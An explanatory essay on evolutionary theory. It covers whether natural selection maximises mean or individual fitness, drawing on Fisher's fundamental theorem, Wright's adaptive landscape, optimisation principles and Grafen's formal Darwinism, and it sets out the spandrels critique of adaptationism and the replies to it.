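Optimality modellers take for granted that selection has made animals about as fit as they can be. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes several ecology textbooks that state this as fact. Population geneticists, who study how gene variants rise and fall in frequency, mostly doubt that anyone can justify the assumption.

The two groups disagree partly because they often mean different things by "selection maximises fitness". It can be a claim about the average fitness of a population or about the fitness of each individual, and it can describe either where evolution stops or which way it moves. Birch (2017) argues in *Fitness Maximization* that none of the four resulting claims entails any of the others.

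In the most familiar picture, selection increases a population's mean fitness. In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright compared a population to a climber in a landscape. Each point in the landscape is a possible genetic make-up of the population, and the height is the population's mean fitness. Selection pushes the population uphill until it reaches a peak. This may not be the highest peak, because reaching a higher one may require crossing a valley first.

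### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930, the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which states that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. A variance measures how widely values spread around their average, so it is never negative. The theorem therefore appeared to prove that a population's mean fitness can never fall. Wright and many others read the theorem this way, and Fisher encouraged them by comparing it to the second law of thermodynamics.

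Geneticists now call this variance the additive genetic variance. A gene variant's average effect is how much an extra copy changes an individual's fitness on average. Adding up the average effects of all an individual's gene copies gives a prediction of its fitness. The additive genetic variance is the variance of these predictions across individuals.

For decades geneticists could derive the result only under special conditions, such as genes that never interact, while Fisher insisted that it was general. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that they had misunderstood which change in fitness he meant. Let *Q* be the frequency of a gene variant and *b* its average effect, and let primes mark the next generation. Mean fitness is the sum of *bQ* over all the variants, so its change has two parts:

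$$\Delta\bar{w} = \sum b\,(Q' - Q) + \sum (b' - b)\,Q'$$

The first sum is the change that would have occurred if the average effects had stayed the same. Only this part equals the genetic variance. Ewens and Lessard (2015) explain in *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that, for populations with separate generations, it equals the additive genetic variance divided by mean fitness. Fisher attributed the second sum to changes in the environment, in which he included the weather, competing species and even the other genes in the population.

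The prisoner's dilemma shows how the first sum can be positive while mean fitness falls. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, each either cooperates or defects, and offspring behave as their parent did. Two cooperators get 3 units of fitness each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defectors therefore do better than cooperators against either kind of opponent. If a few defectors appear in a population of cooperators, they spread until everyone defects, and mean fitness falls from 3 to 1.

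Here is one generation of that decline, starting when half the animals cooperate:

| | Share cooperating | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 1/2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| New shares, old fitnesses | 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.50 |
| Second generation | 1/3 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.89 |

The variance in fitness in the first generation is 0.5625. Dividing it by the mean fitness, 2.25, gives 0.25, which equals the rise from the first row to the second, so the theorem holds. But with fewer cooperators to exploit, both types do worse than before, and mean fitness drops by 0.36.

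Selection, on this reading, always improves a population's fitness for the conditions of a moment ago. Price adds that mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". Fisher knew that mean fitness could fall, and he published an example in 1941. This didn't trouble him, because no species can grow or shrink for long without overrunning the earth or dying out, so the total change in mean fitness has to stay near zero. He wanted to isolate selection's upward push on fitness from the effects that work against it. Price thought the theorem was probably the most anyone had correctly said about rising fitness under realistic conditions, but it disappointed him because the standard of fitness changes from one instant to the next.

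Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, trace the long misunderstanding partly to the different views of evolution that Fisher and Wright promoted. Researchers still disagree about whether the first sum is the part of the change that selection causes. Warren Ewens, who brought Price's reading into mainstream population genetics with *An interpretation and proof of the fundamental theorem of natural selection* (1989), denies that it is, and Birch agrees. In the table, selection produced more defectors, which lowered payoffs, so it seems arbitrary to attribute the rise of 0.25 to selection and the larger fall to the environment.

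### Eggs, predators and shuffled genes

Lewontin described an example that does not rely on game theory. A mutation doubles the number of eggs an animal lays, in a species whose food supply limits how many young can grow up. Carriers of the mutation contribute more of the surviving young, so it spreads to the whole population. Every animal then lays twice as many eggs, but the food supports only as many adults as before, and the extra young die. Selection has acted strongly throughout, yet the animals are no better at finding food or avoiding danger. If a predator begins to hunt the young because they are now so plentiful, the population may even shrink, and selection will still favour the animals that lay more eggs.

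In both of these examples, an animal's fitness depends on what other animals do. Mean fitness can also fall when each genotype has a fixed fitness, if several genes interact. Suppose that some organisms carry one copy of each gene, and that *A* works well with *B* and *a* with *b*. Matched combinations have a fitness of 1 and mismatched ones 0.8. A population that is half *AB* and half *ab* has a mean fitness of 1. If these organisms mate at random and pass on the two genes independently, a quarter of their offspring are mismatched, and mean fitness drops to 0.95. The parents did well because of their combinations of genes, and mating broke up some of those combinations, even though *A* and *B* are as common as before.

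In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a model with two interacting genes in which mean fitness falls over time and the population comes to rest far from any peak. He concluded that Wright's landscape doesn't exist. Wright's picture would allow a population to get stuck on a low peak, but the population in Moran's model stops on a slope.

### When the fittest type cannot breed true

Wright's picture holds in the simple case where a single gene is involved, mating is random, and genotypes differ only in their fixed chances of survival. Mean fitness then rises until the population settles at a peak. (*Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* adds that populations that climb don't usually take the steepest route.) But even at a peak of mean fitness, most individuals may be less fit than they could be.

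The textbook example is sickle-cell anaemia. People with two copies of the sickle-cell variant have the disease, people with one copy are largely free of it and have some protection against malaria, and people with none lack that protection. Where malaria is common, heterozygotes, who have one copy of each variant, are the fittest.

Let the fitnesses be 0.9 for *AA*, 1 for *Aa* and 0.8 for *aa*, which are invented numbers, and let *p* be the share of *A* and *q* the share of *a*. A copy of *A* finds itself paired with another *A* with probability *p* and with an *a* with probability *q*, so the average fitnesses of the two variants' carriers are

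$$w_A = 0.9p + q, \qquad w_a = p + 0.8q$$

These are equal when *p* is two-thirds. *A* spreads when it is rarer than that, because its copies do better than average, and declines when it is more common. When *p* is two-thirds and mating is random, 44 per cent of the population are *AA*, 44 per cent are *Aa* and 11 per cent are *aa*, and mean fitness is 0.933.

Under random mating, mean fitness is highest when the frequency of *A* is two-thirds, yet only 44 per cent of individuals are then of the fittest type, *Aa*. A population made up entirely of *Aa* would have a mean fitness of 1, but a quarter of its offspring would be *AA* and a quarter *aa*, so the mean would fall to 0.925 in one generation. At two-thirds *A*, an extra copy of either variant makes no difference to fitness on average, so the additive genetic variance is zero. Individuals still differ in fitness, but selection no longer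 changes the frequency of *A*.

### When evolution does optimise something

Evolution might still maximise some quantity other than mean fitness. In *When does evolution optimize?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) worked out exactly when evolution has an optimisation principle, which is a score for traits such that evolution always ends with the highest-scoring trait available. In *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) require the score to work under any constraints on the traits. Without this requirement the idea would be empty, because anyone who already knew where evolution would end could invent a score that peaks there.

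Let ρ(*X*, *E*) be the long-run growth rate of a rare type with traits *X* in surroundings *E*. The surroundings include everything outside the individual that affects its survival and reproduction, and the common type in the population helps to shape them. An optimisation principle exists if and only if there are functions ψ and φ such that

$$\operatorname{sign} \rho(X,E) = \operatorname{sign}\,[\psi(X) + \varphi(E)]$$

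In other words, a single number, ψ, must sum up everything about a type's traits that determines whether it can grow, and another single number must do the same for the surroundings. A type with a higher ψ than another must be able to invade it and resist invasion by it.

The hawk–dove game fails this test, because each type can invade the other. So does any set of types that beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, come in three kinds, distinguished by throat colour, and each kind can spread when one of the others is common, so no score could rank all three.

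The prisoner's dilemma has an optimisation principle, since defectors can invade cooperators but cooperators can't invade defectors. Evolution reliably picks the higher-scoring type, and everyone ends up worse off. Gyllenberg and colleagues show that every optimisation principle comes with a "pessimisation principle", by which evolution makes the environment as bad as any available type can endure.

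One of their examples is a fatal infection. An infected host passes it on at a rate β*S*, where *S* is the density of susceptible hosts, and dies at a rate α + *d*, where α is the extra death rate from the disease and *d* is the ordinary death rate. A strain can persist only if *S* is at least (α + *d*)/β. The strain that needs the fewest susceptible hosts wins, because it reduces their density to a level at which no other strain can persist.

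Epidemiologists long held that diseases evolve to maximise R₀, the number of new infections that one infected host causes in an otherwise uninfected population. In this model they are right. But suppose that crowding also kills hosts, so that the ordinary death rate is 1 + *S* instead of constant, and that the birth rate is 5. An uninfected population then settles at a density of 4. Compare two invented strains:

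| | β | α | R₀ | Lowest density of susceptible hosts it can live on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild strain | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Deadly strain | 6 | 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The deadly strain has the higher R₀, but the mild one replaces it. In a crowded, uninfected population, hosts die quickly anyway, so a strain loses relatively little by killing them. Once the disease has reduced the population, hosts would otherwise live longer, so a strain loses more by killing them. An epidemiologist who assumed that evolution maximises R₀ would predict the wrong strain.

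Even a correct optimisation principle may reveal little about the outcome. In a companion paper, *Even in the odd cases when evolution optimizes* (2008), Metz and colleagues took a standard model of the age at which animals mature and varied how the environment limits the population. If crowding affects only how long animals take to mature, the model predicts that higher adult mortality leads to earlier maturity. If crowding affects only the survival of the young, higher adult mortality leads to later maturity, and if it affects only reproduction, adult mortality has no effect on the age at maturity.

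Gyllenberg and colleagues say optimisation principles are the exception, and think textbooks are full of them because such principles simplify the mathematics. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) likewise report that several recent works have found that evolution rarely optimises, at scales up to whole ecosystems.

Gyllenberg and colleagues explain that optimality models can still work because, at an ESS, each individual has the highest fitness available in the environment that the population has created. A biologist who measures that environment in the field can therefore calculate the best trait and often find it. Researchers studying dung flies did roughly this when they measured how long males spent searching for mates. Biologists can't use the method to predict how the environment will change, so it is of little use for working out how fish will evolve under a new fishing regime.

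### Individuals that act as if maximising

Behavioural ecologists can accept nearly all of this, since most of them are concerned with whether individuals maximise their own fitness. When everyone defects in the prisoner's dilemma, each individual gets 1, and any individual that cooperated alone would get 0. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, point to such games as evidence that individuals can maximise their fitness without the average being high.

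The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to put the claim about individuals on a firm mathematical footing, in a project that he calls formal Darwinism. Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, sets two descriptions of a population side by side. One tracks changes in gene frequencies. The other, borrowed from economics, describes an agent choosing from a set of options the one that gives the most of some quantity. Grafen then proves four links between them. Informally:

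1. If every individual has the best option, gene frequencies are not expected to change, and no available alternative would spread.
2. If all individuals fall short of the best by the same amount, gene frequencies are not expected to change, but some available alternative would spread if it appeared.
3. If individuals differ in how well they do, each gene variant is expected to change in frequency according to how closely having it goes with doing well.
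4. If there is no selection and no available alternative would spread, every individual has the best option.

This quantity is expected offspring relative to the rest of the population, so it can reasonably be called fitness. The proofs allow for any number of genes interacting in any way. They leave out mutation, and this first version also leaves out social behaviour and cases where fitness depends on how common a type is. Grafen later covered social behaviour by replacing an individual's own fitness with inclusive fitness, which also counts the individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction.

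The links are true, but they don't show that populations end up with the best option. In the *AA*, *Aa* and *aa* example, the population settles at two-thirds *A*, where most individuals have less than the highest fitness. The fourth link doesn't apply there, because a variant that gave all its carriers the fitness of *Aa* would spread if it existed. The first link does apply to a population made up entirely of *Aa*, but that population moves away from the optimum in the next generation. Grafen acknowledges such cases, but replies that selection builds good design by changing gene frequencies, and that the reshuffling of genes by mating contributes nothing to design.

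This explains why he finds the links important, but ecologists assume more than the links provide. Okasha and Paternotte identify two further assumptions: that the range of available variants isn't too narrow, and that the genetics doesn't prevent the best one from taking over. Grafen's links would hold even if both assumptions were usually false. Okasha and Paternotte argue that if studies that assume maximisation keep succeeding, their success is what justifies the assumption. They think the links may be more useful as a set of conditions that any good definition of fitness must meet.

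### Short-term and long-term evolution

A different defence relies on the mutations that Grafen left out. In a 1997 working paper, Bergman, Eshel and Feldman distinguish short-term evolution, in which selection sorts the gene variants already present, from long-term evolution, in which new variants keep arriving. They think the ESS approach belongs to the second, whereas population genetics mostly studies the first. Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar. It makes temporary stops that depend on genetic detail, and new passengers (mutations) can set it moving again. It stops for good only where no mutant with a different trait can do better.

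The equilibrium at two-thirds *A* is temporary. Suppose that a mutation produces a variant whose carriers all have a fitness of 1, whatever their other copy of the gene is. The mean fitness is 0.933, so the variant has an advantage of about 7 per cent. Unless chance eliminates it early on, it will spread until nearly everyone has the highest fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, universal defection is already the final equilibrium, and no mutant that merely cooperates can displace it. The long-term argument therefore supports the claim about individuals but not the claim about averages.

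Natural selection also takes time to reach an optimum. In a 2001 paper, Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman expected optimal outcomes only if selection on the trait stays the same throughout the slow transition from one genetic equilibrium to the next. They expected populations in a newly colonised habitat to be near a short-term equilibrium. Some populations have no final equilibrium, because if type A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the types may keep replacing one another indefinitely.

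The claim that selection maximises fitness therefore holds only for individuals, and only under certain conditions. If selection on a trait has stayed much the same for long enough, the genetics has let the best available variant take over, and the population has reached an equilibrium, then individuals will tend to have the trait that gives them the highest fitness they can get, given what the others are doing. Nobody can show by mathematics alone that these conditions hold for a particular trait.

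Some traits do seem close to the best available. Birch suggests that in those cases biologists can use the theory in reverse and infer that the special conditions probably held in the past. They can then test that inference against separate evidence about how the ancestors mated and how the trait is inherited.

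## What was the spandrels critique, and how was it answered?

By the late 1970s, Gould and Lewontin thought too many biologists had stopped asking whether selection had produced a trait and asked only what the trait was for. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), they called this habit the adaptationist programme. They agreed with their opponents that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, but objected to how little evidence biologists required before attributing a particular trait to it.

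"Panglossian" refers to Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*, who believes that everything is for the best and that we have noses so that we can wear spectacles.

### Leftover spaces

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on four rounded arches that meet at right angles, leaving a tapering triangular space between each pair of neighbouring arches. The mosaic in each space shows an evangelist above a man representing a biblical river, who pours water into the narrowing corner under his feet. Setting a dome on four round arches in this way always produces these spaces, and the artists used what was there, though the pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for them. The four spaces also explain why the mosaics of the round dome above are divided into quarters.

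Gould and Lewontin called the spaces under a dome spandrels, and biologists now use the word for by-products. Philip Steadman's *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives* reports two objections. The first is that the correct word for these spaces is "pendentives". The second, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that the builders could have supported the dome on brackets, or on squinches, which are small arches across the corners of the square base. They may therefore have chosen pendentives because these make a good surface for mosaics.

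This weakens the example more than the argument. Whether the spaces at St Mark's are by-products now depends on why the builders preferred them, and we can't learn that from how well the evangelists fit.

### Separate traits and trade-offs

Gould and Lewontin described adaptationists as dividing an organism into traits and explaining each as the best design for some job. They used the human chin, which results from two regions of growth in the lower jaw, to show how this can go wrong. A biologist who asks what the chin is for may be asking about something that selection never acted on separately.

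Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, agreed that it would be absurd to look for an adaptation behind every smallest part of an animal, but doubted that the average evolutionist did so. He wrote that selection acts on whole individuals, and that the chin is a compromise between two growth regions that are each under selection. This more or less grants that the chin itself may have no function. Mayr also held that all of Gould and Lewontin's alternatives ultimately depend on natural selection and belong to any well-conducted adaptationist programme. If adaptationism is that broad, the chin supports it whether or not it has a function.

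When a part turns out to be less than optimal, the biologist takes a second step and says that improving it would have made something else worse, so the poor part still belongs to the best possible whole. Pangloss reasons like this about his syphilis. He says that if Columbus had not caught the disease in the West Indies, Europe would have neither chocolate nor cochineal (a red dye).

The biologist David Queller objected to the comparison in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (1995), a parody of the 1979 paper. He points out that Pangloss treats syphilis as an unwanted result of something else, not as good for anything itself, and that this is the kind of explanation Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider. Queller is right that trade-offs and by-products are alike. Both explain a bad feature by tying it to a good one, and either explanation is only as good as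 the evidence for the tie. When ornithologists suspect that a large clutch reduces the number of offspring a great tit has later, they can measure the reduction. Gould and Lewontin's complaint holds against trade-offs that a biologist brings in after a failure and never measures.

### Present use and past origin

Boston's Museum of Science, in a label beside its model *Tyrannosaurus*, called the animal's tiny front legs a puzzle because they could not reach its mouth, and suggested that they helped it get up from lying down. Gould and Lewontin didn't doubt that the animal used them for something. But its ancestors had longer front legs, and a use for short ones doesn't explain why they shrank. Gould and Lewontin thought the legs probably shrank as a side effect of the growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs.

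Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, suspected that biologists kept confusing a feature's current use with its origin partly because they lacked a word. Some biologists called any feature that now raises fitness an adaptation, while others kept the term for features that selection had built for their present use. Gould and Vrba sided with the second group and coined "exaptation" for a useful feature that selection did not build for its present use. Such a feature may have evolved for another use or for none.

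Their first example is from Darwin. The bones of a newborn mammal's skull have not yet fused, and the open seams between them help it through birth. Young birds and reptiles have the same seams, even though they hatch from eggs. Darwin therefore declined to call the seams an adaptation for birth, though they may be indispensable to it.

A single organ can involve both adaptation and exaptation. The black heron of Africa hunts by spreading its wings over shallow water and looking for fish in the shade. Its wings seem no different from those of closely related herons that don't hunt this way, so the wing is an exaptation for shading. The posture appears to have a genetic basis of its own, and Gould and Vrba count it as an adaptation for fishing.

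Claims about a trait's origin are harder to check than claims about its use, but they can sometimes be checked. Gould and Vrba wrote that a small running dinosaur with feathers, ancestral to birds, would prove that feathers did not evolve for flight. Since 1996 palaeontologists have described many feathered dinosaurs that could not fly. Most are cousins of birds rather than ancestors, but they make it very likely that feathers evolved before flight.

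The case of the spotted hyena is less settled. The female has an enlarged clitoris that she can erect like a penis, and her labia are fused into a false scrotum. When two hyenas meet, each lifts a hind leg and lets the other sniff and lick its genitals for 10 to 15 seconds. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, could think of no other purpose for the female's anatomy and suggested that it had evolved for this greeting.

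Gould and Vrba proposed a rival explanation. Female spotted hyenas are larger than males and dominate them. If selection favoured this through high levels of androgens (male sex hormones), the females' male-looking genitals could have followed automatically, because the clitoris and the penis develop from the same structure in the embryo. A 1979 study by Racey and Skinner had found equal androgen levels in the blood of male and female spotted hyenas. In two related species, females have much lower androgen levels than males, don't dominate them, and lack the male-looking genitals.

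These findings make a hormonal link plausible, but they don't show which of the linked features selection favoured. Gould and Vrba admitted that selection could also have favoured the genitals, with size and dominance following as by-products. They cared more that Kruuk, in an otherwise exhaustive book, had never considered that the genitals might be the by-product.

*Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, uses penguins to argue against the new word. Penguin wings are flying wings that selection has modified for swimming, and the earliest known fossil penguins were flightless swimmers with less modified wings. On this view, a change of function is ordinary adaptive evolution. Gould and Vrba had allowed for such cases, saying that an exaptation will usually acquire adaptations to its new role later. They added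 that they would not have written their paper if every exaptation had begun as an adaptation for something else. The word is therefore useful, if at all, for features that began as by-products. Gould's later article *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* calls these features spandrels whether or not they ever become useful. One of its examples is the hollow in the shell of certain snails, which use it as a brood chamber.

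### The bluebird studies

Gould and Lewontin said they would have objected less if biologists had been willing to let the search for an adaptive explanation fail. In their experience, when one adaptive explanation failed, biologists proposed another, and when they had none to offer, they trusted that one would turn up. For example, biologists once thought the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that they worked as a sieve to keep out large particles. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the sieve explanation might well be right, but they were bothered that a failure never seemed to prompt anyone to try a different kind of explanation.

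Their fullest example is a 1976 study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. While a male was away looking for food, Barash placed a stuffed male near the nest. When the live male returned, Barash counted its aggressive approaches to the model and to its mate. He did this three times at each of two nests, at ten-day intervals, once before the female had laid and twice after.

In the first trial the males were very aggressive towards the model and somewhat less so towards their mates. Over the next two trials their aggression towards the model fell steadily, and their aggression towards their mates dropped almost to nothing. Barash thought the males were protecting their paternity. On his account, a strange male might father some of the eggs before the female lays, but not after, so her mate should drive him off before then, and perhaps drive her off too if he can find another female.

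But the males might have got used to the model. Each had already seen the stuffed bird do nothing once before the second trial and twice before the third, so the falling counts could reflect either the nesting stage or habituation. Gould and Lewontin proposed the obvious test of showing the model to a male for the first time after his mate has laid. If he attacks it as fiercely as the others did before laying, habituation is the better explanation, but if he ignores it, Barash's account gains considerable support.

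Eugene Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1978 with eastern bluebirds, a closely related species, and added a stuffed female. They hoped to confirm Barash's result but could not. No male approached his mate aggressively after inspecting the model, at any stage of nesting. The females often approached the stuffed male, and they attacked the stuffed female more than the males attacked the stuffed male.

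Morton and colleagues then suggested that spare females might be scarce among eastern bluebirds and plentiful among mountain bluebirds. A male who can't replace his mate would do better not to drive her away. They concluded that both studies were consistent with evolutionary theory, as they presumed "any careful study would" be. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if no careful study can count against it.

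Barash's specific prediction failed in the second species, and Morton and colleagues reported the failure plainly. Only the general belief that some adaptive explanation must exist survived. Morton and colleagues' replacement explanation could also be tested, by counting the unmated females in both species or by checking whether males treat their mates more roughly where there are many unmated females. Until someone does this, the only evidence for the explanation is the result that prompted it.

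Later observations support Morton and colleagues' account of the birds' behaviour. Patricia Gowaty, who has studied bluebirds for many years, told UGA Research Magazine that females fairly often fight one another, but that aggression between the sexes is "almost nonexistent". Barash may still have been right that male bluebirds protect their paternity, though his six trials could not have shown whether they do. In *Certainty of paternity and paternal investment in eastern bluebirds and tree swallows*, researchers removed females on two mornings during laying and then let them return. The males usually tried to mate with them at once, which the researchers took as a sign that a mate's absence threatens a male's paternity.

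### Five alternatives

Gould and Lewontin set out five alternatives to the idea that selection shaped a trait directly for its current function. They presented the list as a return to Darwin, who complained in 1872 that critics had wrongly described him as relying on selection alone. Mayr answered that some of Darwin's extra mechanisms, such as the inherited effects of using an organ, had since proved false, though none of the five alternatives depends on inherited effects of use.

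The first alternative is chance. Drift can override selection as well as act in its absence. If one variant is 1 per cent worse than another, drift will often leave a population of a hundred or fewer with the worse one. A useful new variant may also die out in its first few generations. Its chance of lasting is roughly twice its fitness advantage, so a leg-lengthening variant that raised its first carriers' fitness by 5 per cent would die out about nine times in ten.

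A trait may also change because selection changed something else that develops with it. In some mites, flies and beetles that feed on short-lived fungi, females breed while they are still larvae. The young eat their mother from the inside, and a few days later their own young eat them. Selection presumably favoured the rapid turnover of generations, and it would be a mistake to look for a separate benefit in the mothers' larval shape.

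Gould and Lewontin also have a quantitative example, which concerns brains. Brain weight rises with body weight approximately as

$$\text{brain} = k \times \text{body}^{\,b}$$

Across species, the exponent *b* relating brain weight to body weight is about 0.66, so an animal twice as heavy has a brain about 58 per cent heavier. Gould and Lewontin accept that selection is responsible for this figure, since it recurs in all the major groups of vertebrates. Among adults of a single species, *b* is only 0.2 to 0.4. Biologists, including Gould, had tried to find an adaptive reason for the lower figure. But the geneticist Russell Lande worked out from breeding experiments on mice that selection on body size alone gives a *b* of 0.35. Doubling body weight this way makes the brain about 27 per cent heavier without any selection for brain size.

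Thirdly, selection and a good fit to the surroundings can each occur without the other. Selection can spread a trait that leaves animals no better adapted, as in Lewontin's example of a mutation for laying twice as many eggs. Corals and sponges, meanwhile, often have shapes that suit the local current because the current moulds them as they grow. Genetically identical members of one colony take different shapes in different spots, so selection among genes can't explain the differences, although it may explain the ability to respond to the current.

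In the fourth case, one problem has several good solutions. On rocky, windy coasts the West Indian land snail *Cerion* nearly always has a white, thick, squat shell. It can develop the whiteness in two ways, the thickness in two and the squatness in three, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Selection explains why the shells are white, thick and squat, but probably not why the combination differs from island to island.

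The last category is by-products that later become useful. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher studied a V-shaped pattern that recurs in the shells of molluscs and brachiopods, sometimes as ridges and sometimes as colour. In many clams the colours are hidden, because the animal lives buried or a thick outer layer covers the shell. In a few species, though, the pattern is useful. *Pteria zebra* lives on the branches of hydrozoans, small colonial sea animals, where its stripes work as mimicry. Another clam has V-shaped translucent windows in its shell, with algae living beneath them.

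Seilacher's case is strong because he had evidence beyond the lack of an obvious use. The colour pattern varies widely where it seems to do nothing and much less in *Pteria zebra*, as expected if selection had begun to act on it only there. Gould and Lewontin put even more weight on limits in how embryos develop, which they thought could explain more about animals' basic body plans than selection does.

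### Should adaptive explanations come first?

Mayr defended the habit of trying one adaptive explanation after another. He argued that almost any change might have come about by chance, but nobody can prove that it did. A biologist can, however, make selection probable by showing that it would favour the trait. Biologists should therefore attribute a trait to chance only after every attempt to explain it by selection has failed. Trying a second hypothesis when the first fails is also normal in science. Researchers studying how birds navigate, for example, tested the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn.

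Mayr also pointed to discoveries that came from asking what a structure is for. William Harvey asked why veins have valves, which helped him discover the circulation of the blood. Mayr thought that without similar questions, biologists might still not know what the thymus or the pituitary does.

This is a good defence of asking what organs do, but Harvey was working more than two centuries before the *Origin of Species*, and his answer would stand however the valves had arisen. Mayr's argument about probability is weaker, because it infers that selection probably produced a trait from the fact that selection would favour it, which is the inference in dispute. If the female hyena's genitals are useful in the meeting ceremony, selection would favour them today even if they began as a side effect of her hormones. Mayr's rule also has no clear stopping point, since an inventive biologist can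 always think of another adaptive explanation. And it treats whatever selection fails to explain as chance, although the mice and the clams show that biologists can test a by-product hypothesis directly.

Elsewhere in the same paper Mayr describes stronger evidence of adaptation than plausibility. Distantly related fleas that live on the same kind of host often have similar bristles, which match the host's hair so closely that a specialist can correctly describe some features of the host from an unfamiliar flea. One lineage might have acquired suitable bristles by luck or as a side effect, but it is hard to believe that many did so independently.

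Maynard Smith argued that modellers test their guesses about goals and limits, not optimality itself. Some of those guesses have failed, which answers the charge that adaptive explanations never fail. But the method assumes that a trait is an adaptation, so a biologist can't use it to find out whether the trait is one.

*Adaptationalist imperatives and panglossian paradigms* (1985) argues that what Gould and Lewontin criticize as faults are essential features of research under any theory in which some quantity is always at a maximum or minimum. For example, a physicist who sees light take an unexpected path looks for something odd in the glass before doubting the rule that light takes the quickest route. But the physicist can measure the glass separately, and a biologist who invokes an unknown function or an unmeasured trade-off has not yet done the equivalent.

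Gould and Lewontin expected their opponents to call the paper a caricature, so they answered the charge in advance. They wrote that biologists admit drift and other alternatives in principle but confine them to cases so rare that they never matter. Their opponents made the charge anyway. Mayr thought that few living evolutionists held the extreme view and that the paper was "breaking in open doors". Queller suggested that Gould and Lewontin may have invented the adaptationists they described.

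But both men conceded a good deal. Mayr called the attack on unsupported adaptive explanations "fully justified" and said that evolutionists must pay more attention to constraints. Queller compared the sociobiology of the 1970s, which explained social behaviour by natural selection, to a gold rush in which prospectors staked claims faster than they could test them. In his view, the stories that critics complain about are hypotheses, which take time to test. The remaining disagreement is about how common the bad practice was. None of them established this, because Gould and Lewontin picked their examples, and Mayr and Queller gave their impressions of the field.

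By-product stories are as easy to invent as adaptive ones, and Gould and Lewontin sometimes held them to a lower standard. They called their explanation of the tyrannosaur's front legs "likely" without giving any measurements, though they did say how to test it, by studying how the proportions of such animals change with size. A biologist who calls a trait a by-product needs to name the feature that selection did favour, explain why the two are linked, and predict what happens to one when the other changes. The explanation of the mouse brains meets this standard, but the explanation of the front legs does not, on the evidence Gould and Lewontin gave.

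### What biologists did afterwards

Outside biology, many readers took the paper for a refutation of adaptationism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor once told Dennett that adaptationism was "completely bankrupt", and Dennett complained in a letter on the biology blog Sandwalk (2011) that many others had read the paper the same way. Dennett had defended the "Panglossian paradigm" in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), and in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) he wrote that adaptationist reasoning "is not optional", though biologists can repair its flaws. Gould replied in *Darwinian Fundamentalism* (1997), attacking what he called ultra-Darwinism. But the 1979 paper had asked for other kinds of explanation alongside selection, so on this point Dennett's reading is more accurate than Fodor's.

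Pievani and Serrelli (2011) report that many researchers have adopted the term "exaptation" since 1982. Queller, who was critical of the spandrels paper, believed by 1995 that biologists were paying more attention to non-adaptive explanations. He thought the paper might deserve part of the credit, but that biologists may also have run out of easy adaptive discoveries. By then, the body-plan approach that Gould and Lewontin recommended had not attracted a rush of research, and adaptationist work was growing in continental Europe, where that approach came from.

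Biologists still normally started from adaptive expectations. In a 1980s paper on starlings, Hoffenberg et al. open by arguing that males "should evolve anticuckoldry behavior", because a male who raises another's young loses by it. Barash had begun from much the same idea. This approach is fine as long as the expectation comes before the data and the data can contradict it.

The best evidence about practice comes from Winsor's study, which Queller summarises, of how later papers cited the critique. A large share of them mentioned the non-adaptive alternatives, explained why these did not apply, and settled on an adaptive explanation. The researchers may have tested the alternatives and rejected them, or they may have named them only to dismiss them, as Gould and Lewontin had complained in 1979 that biologists did. To tell which, one would have to check each paper for data that could have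 favoured an alternative.

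## When does a constraint explain a failed prediction?

When an animal does worse than an optimality model predicts, a biologist can say that the better option was never available to it. This may well be true, but it is easy to say, because an unnoticed constraint could explain almost any failure.

### Development, history, materials and trade-offs

In 1985, Maynard Smith and eight colleagues defined a developmental constraint as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes", or a limit on how much phenotypes can vary, caused by how the developmental system is built and works. Phenotypes are organisms' observable traits, and development is growth from egg to adult. The definition covers variants that rarely arise as well as those that never do.

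A lineage's history also limits its evolution. The recurrent laryngeal nerve connects the brain to the larynx (the voice box), but it runs down past the larynx, round the large blood vessels near the heart, and back up the neck. The detour is about 10 centimetres in humans, and in large giraffes the nerve is nearly 5 metres long, according to McGill University. Wedel (2012), in *A monument of inefficiency*, explains that the nerve forms in the embryo before the neck develops. All living four-limbed vertebrates share its route, so Wedel infers that dinosaurs did too. In the dinosaurs with the longest necks, at 14 metres, the nerve cells would have been at least 28 metres long. Development keeps the nerve on this route, which dates from ancestors in which the detour was small.

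Other limits are physical. Dawkins's example is that birds can't grow wings of titanium alloy. A trade-off is different because the option exists but has a drawback. Some great tits lay twelve eggs. If most lay fewer because a large clutch harms the parent, then selection keeps clutches small.

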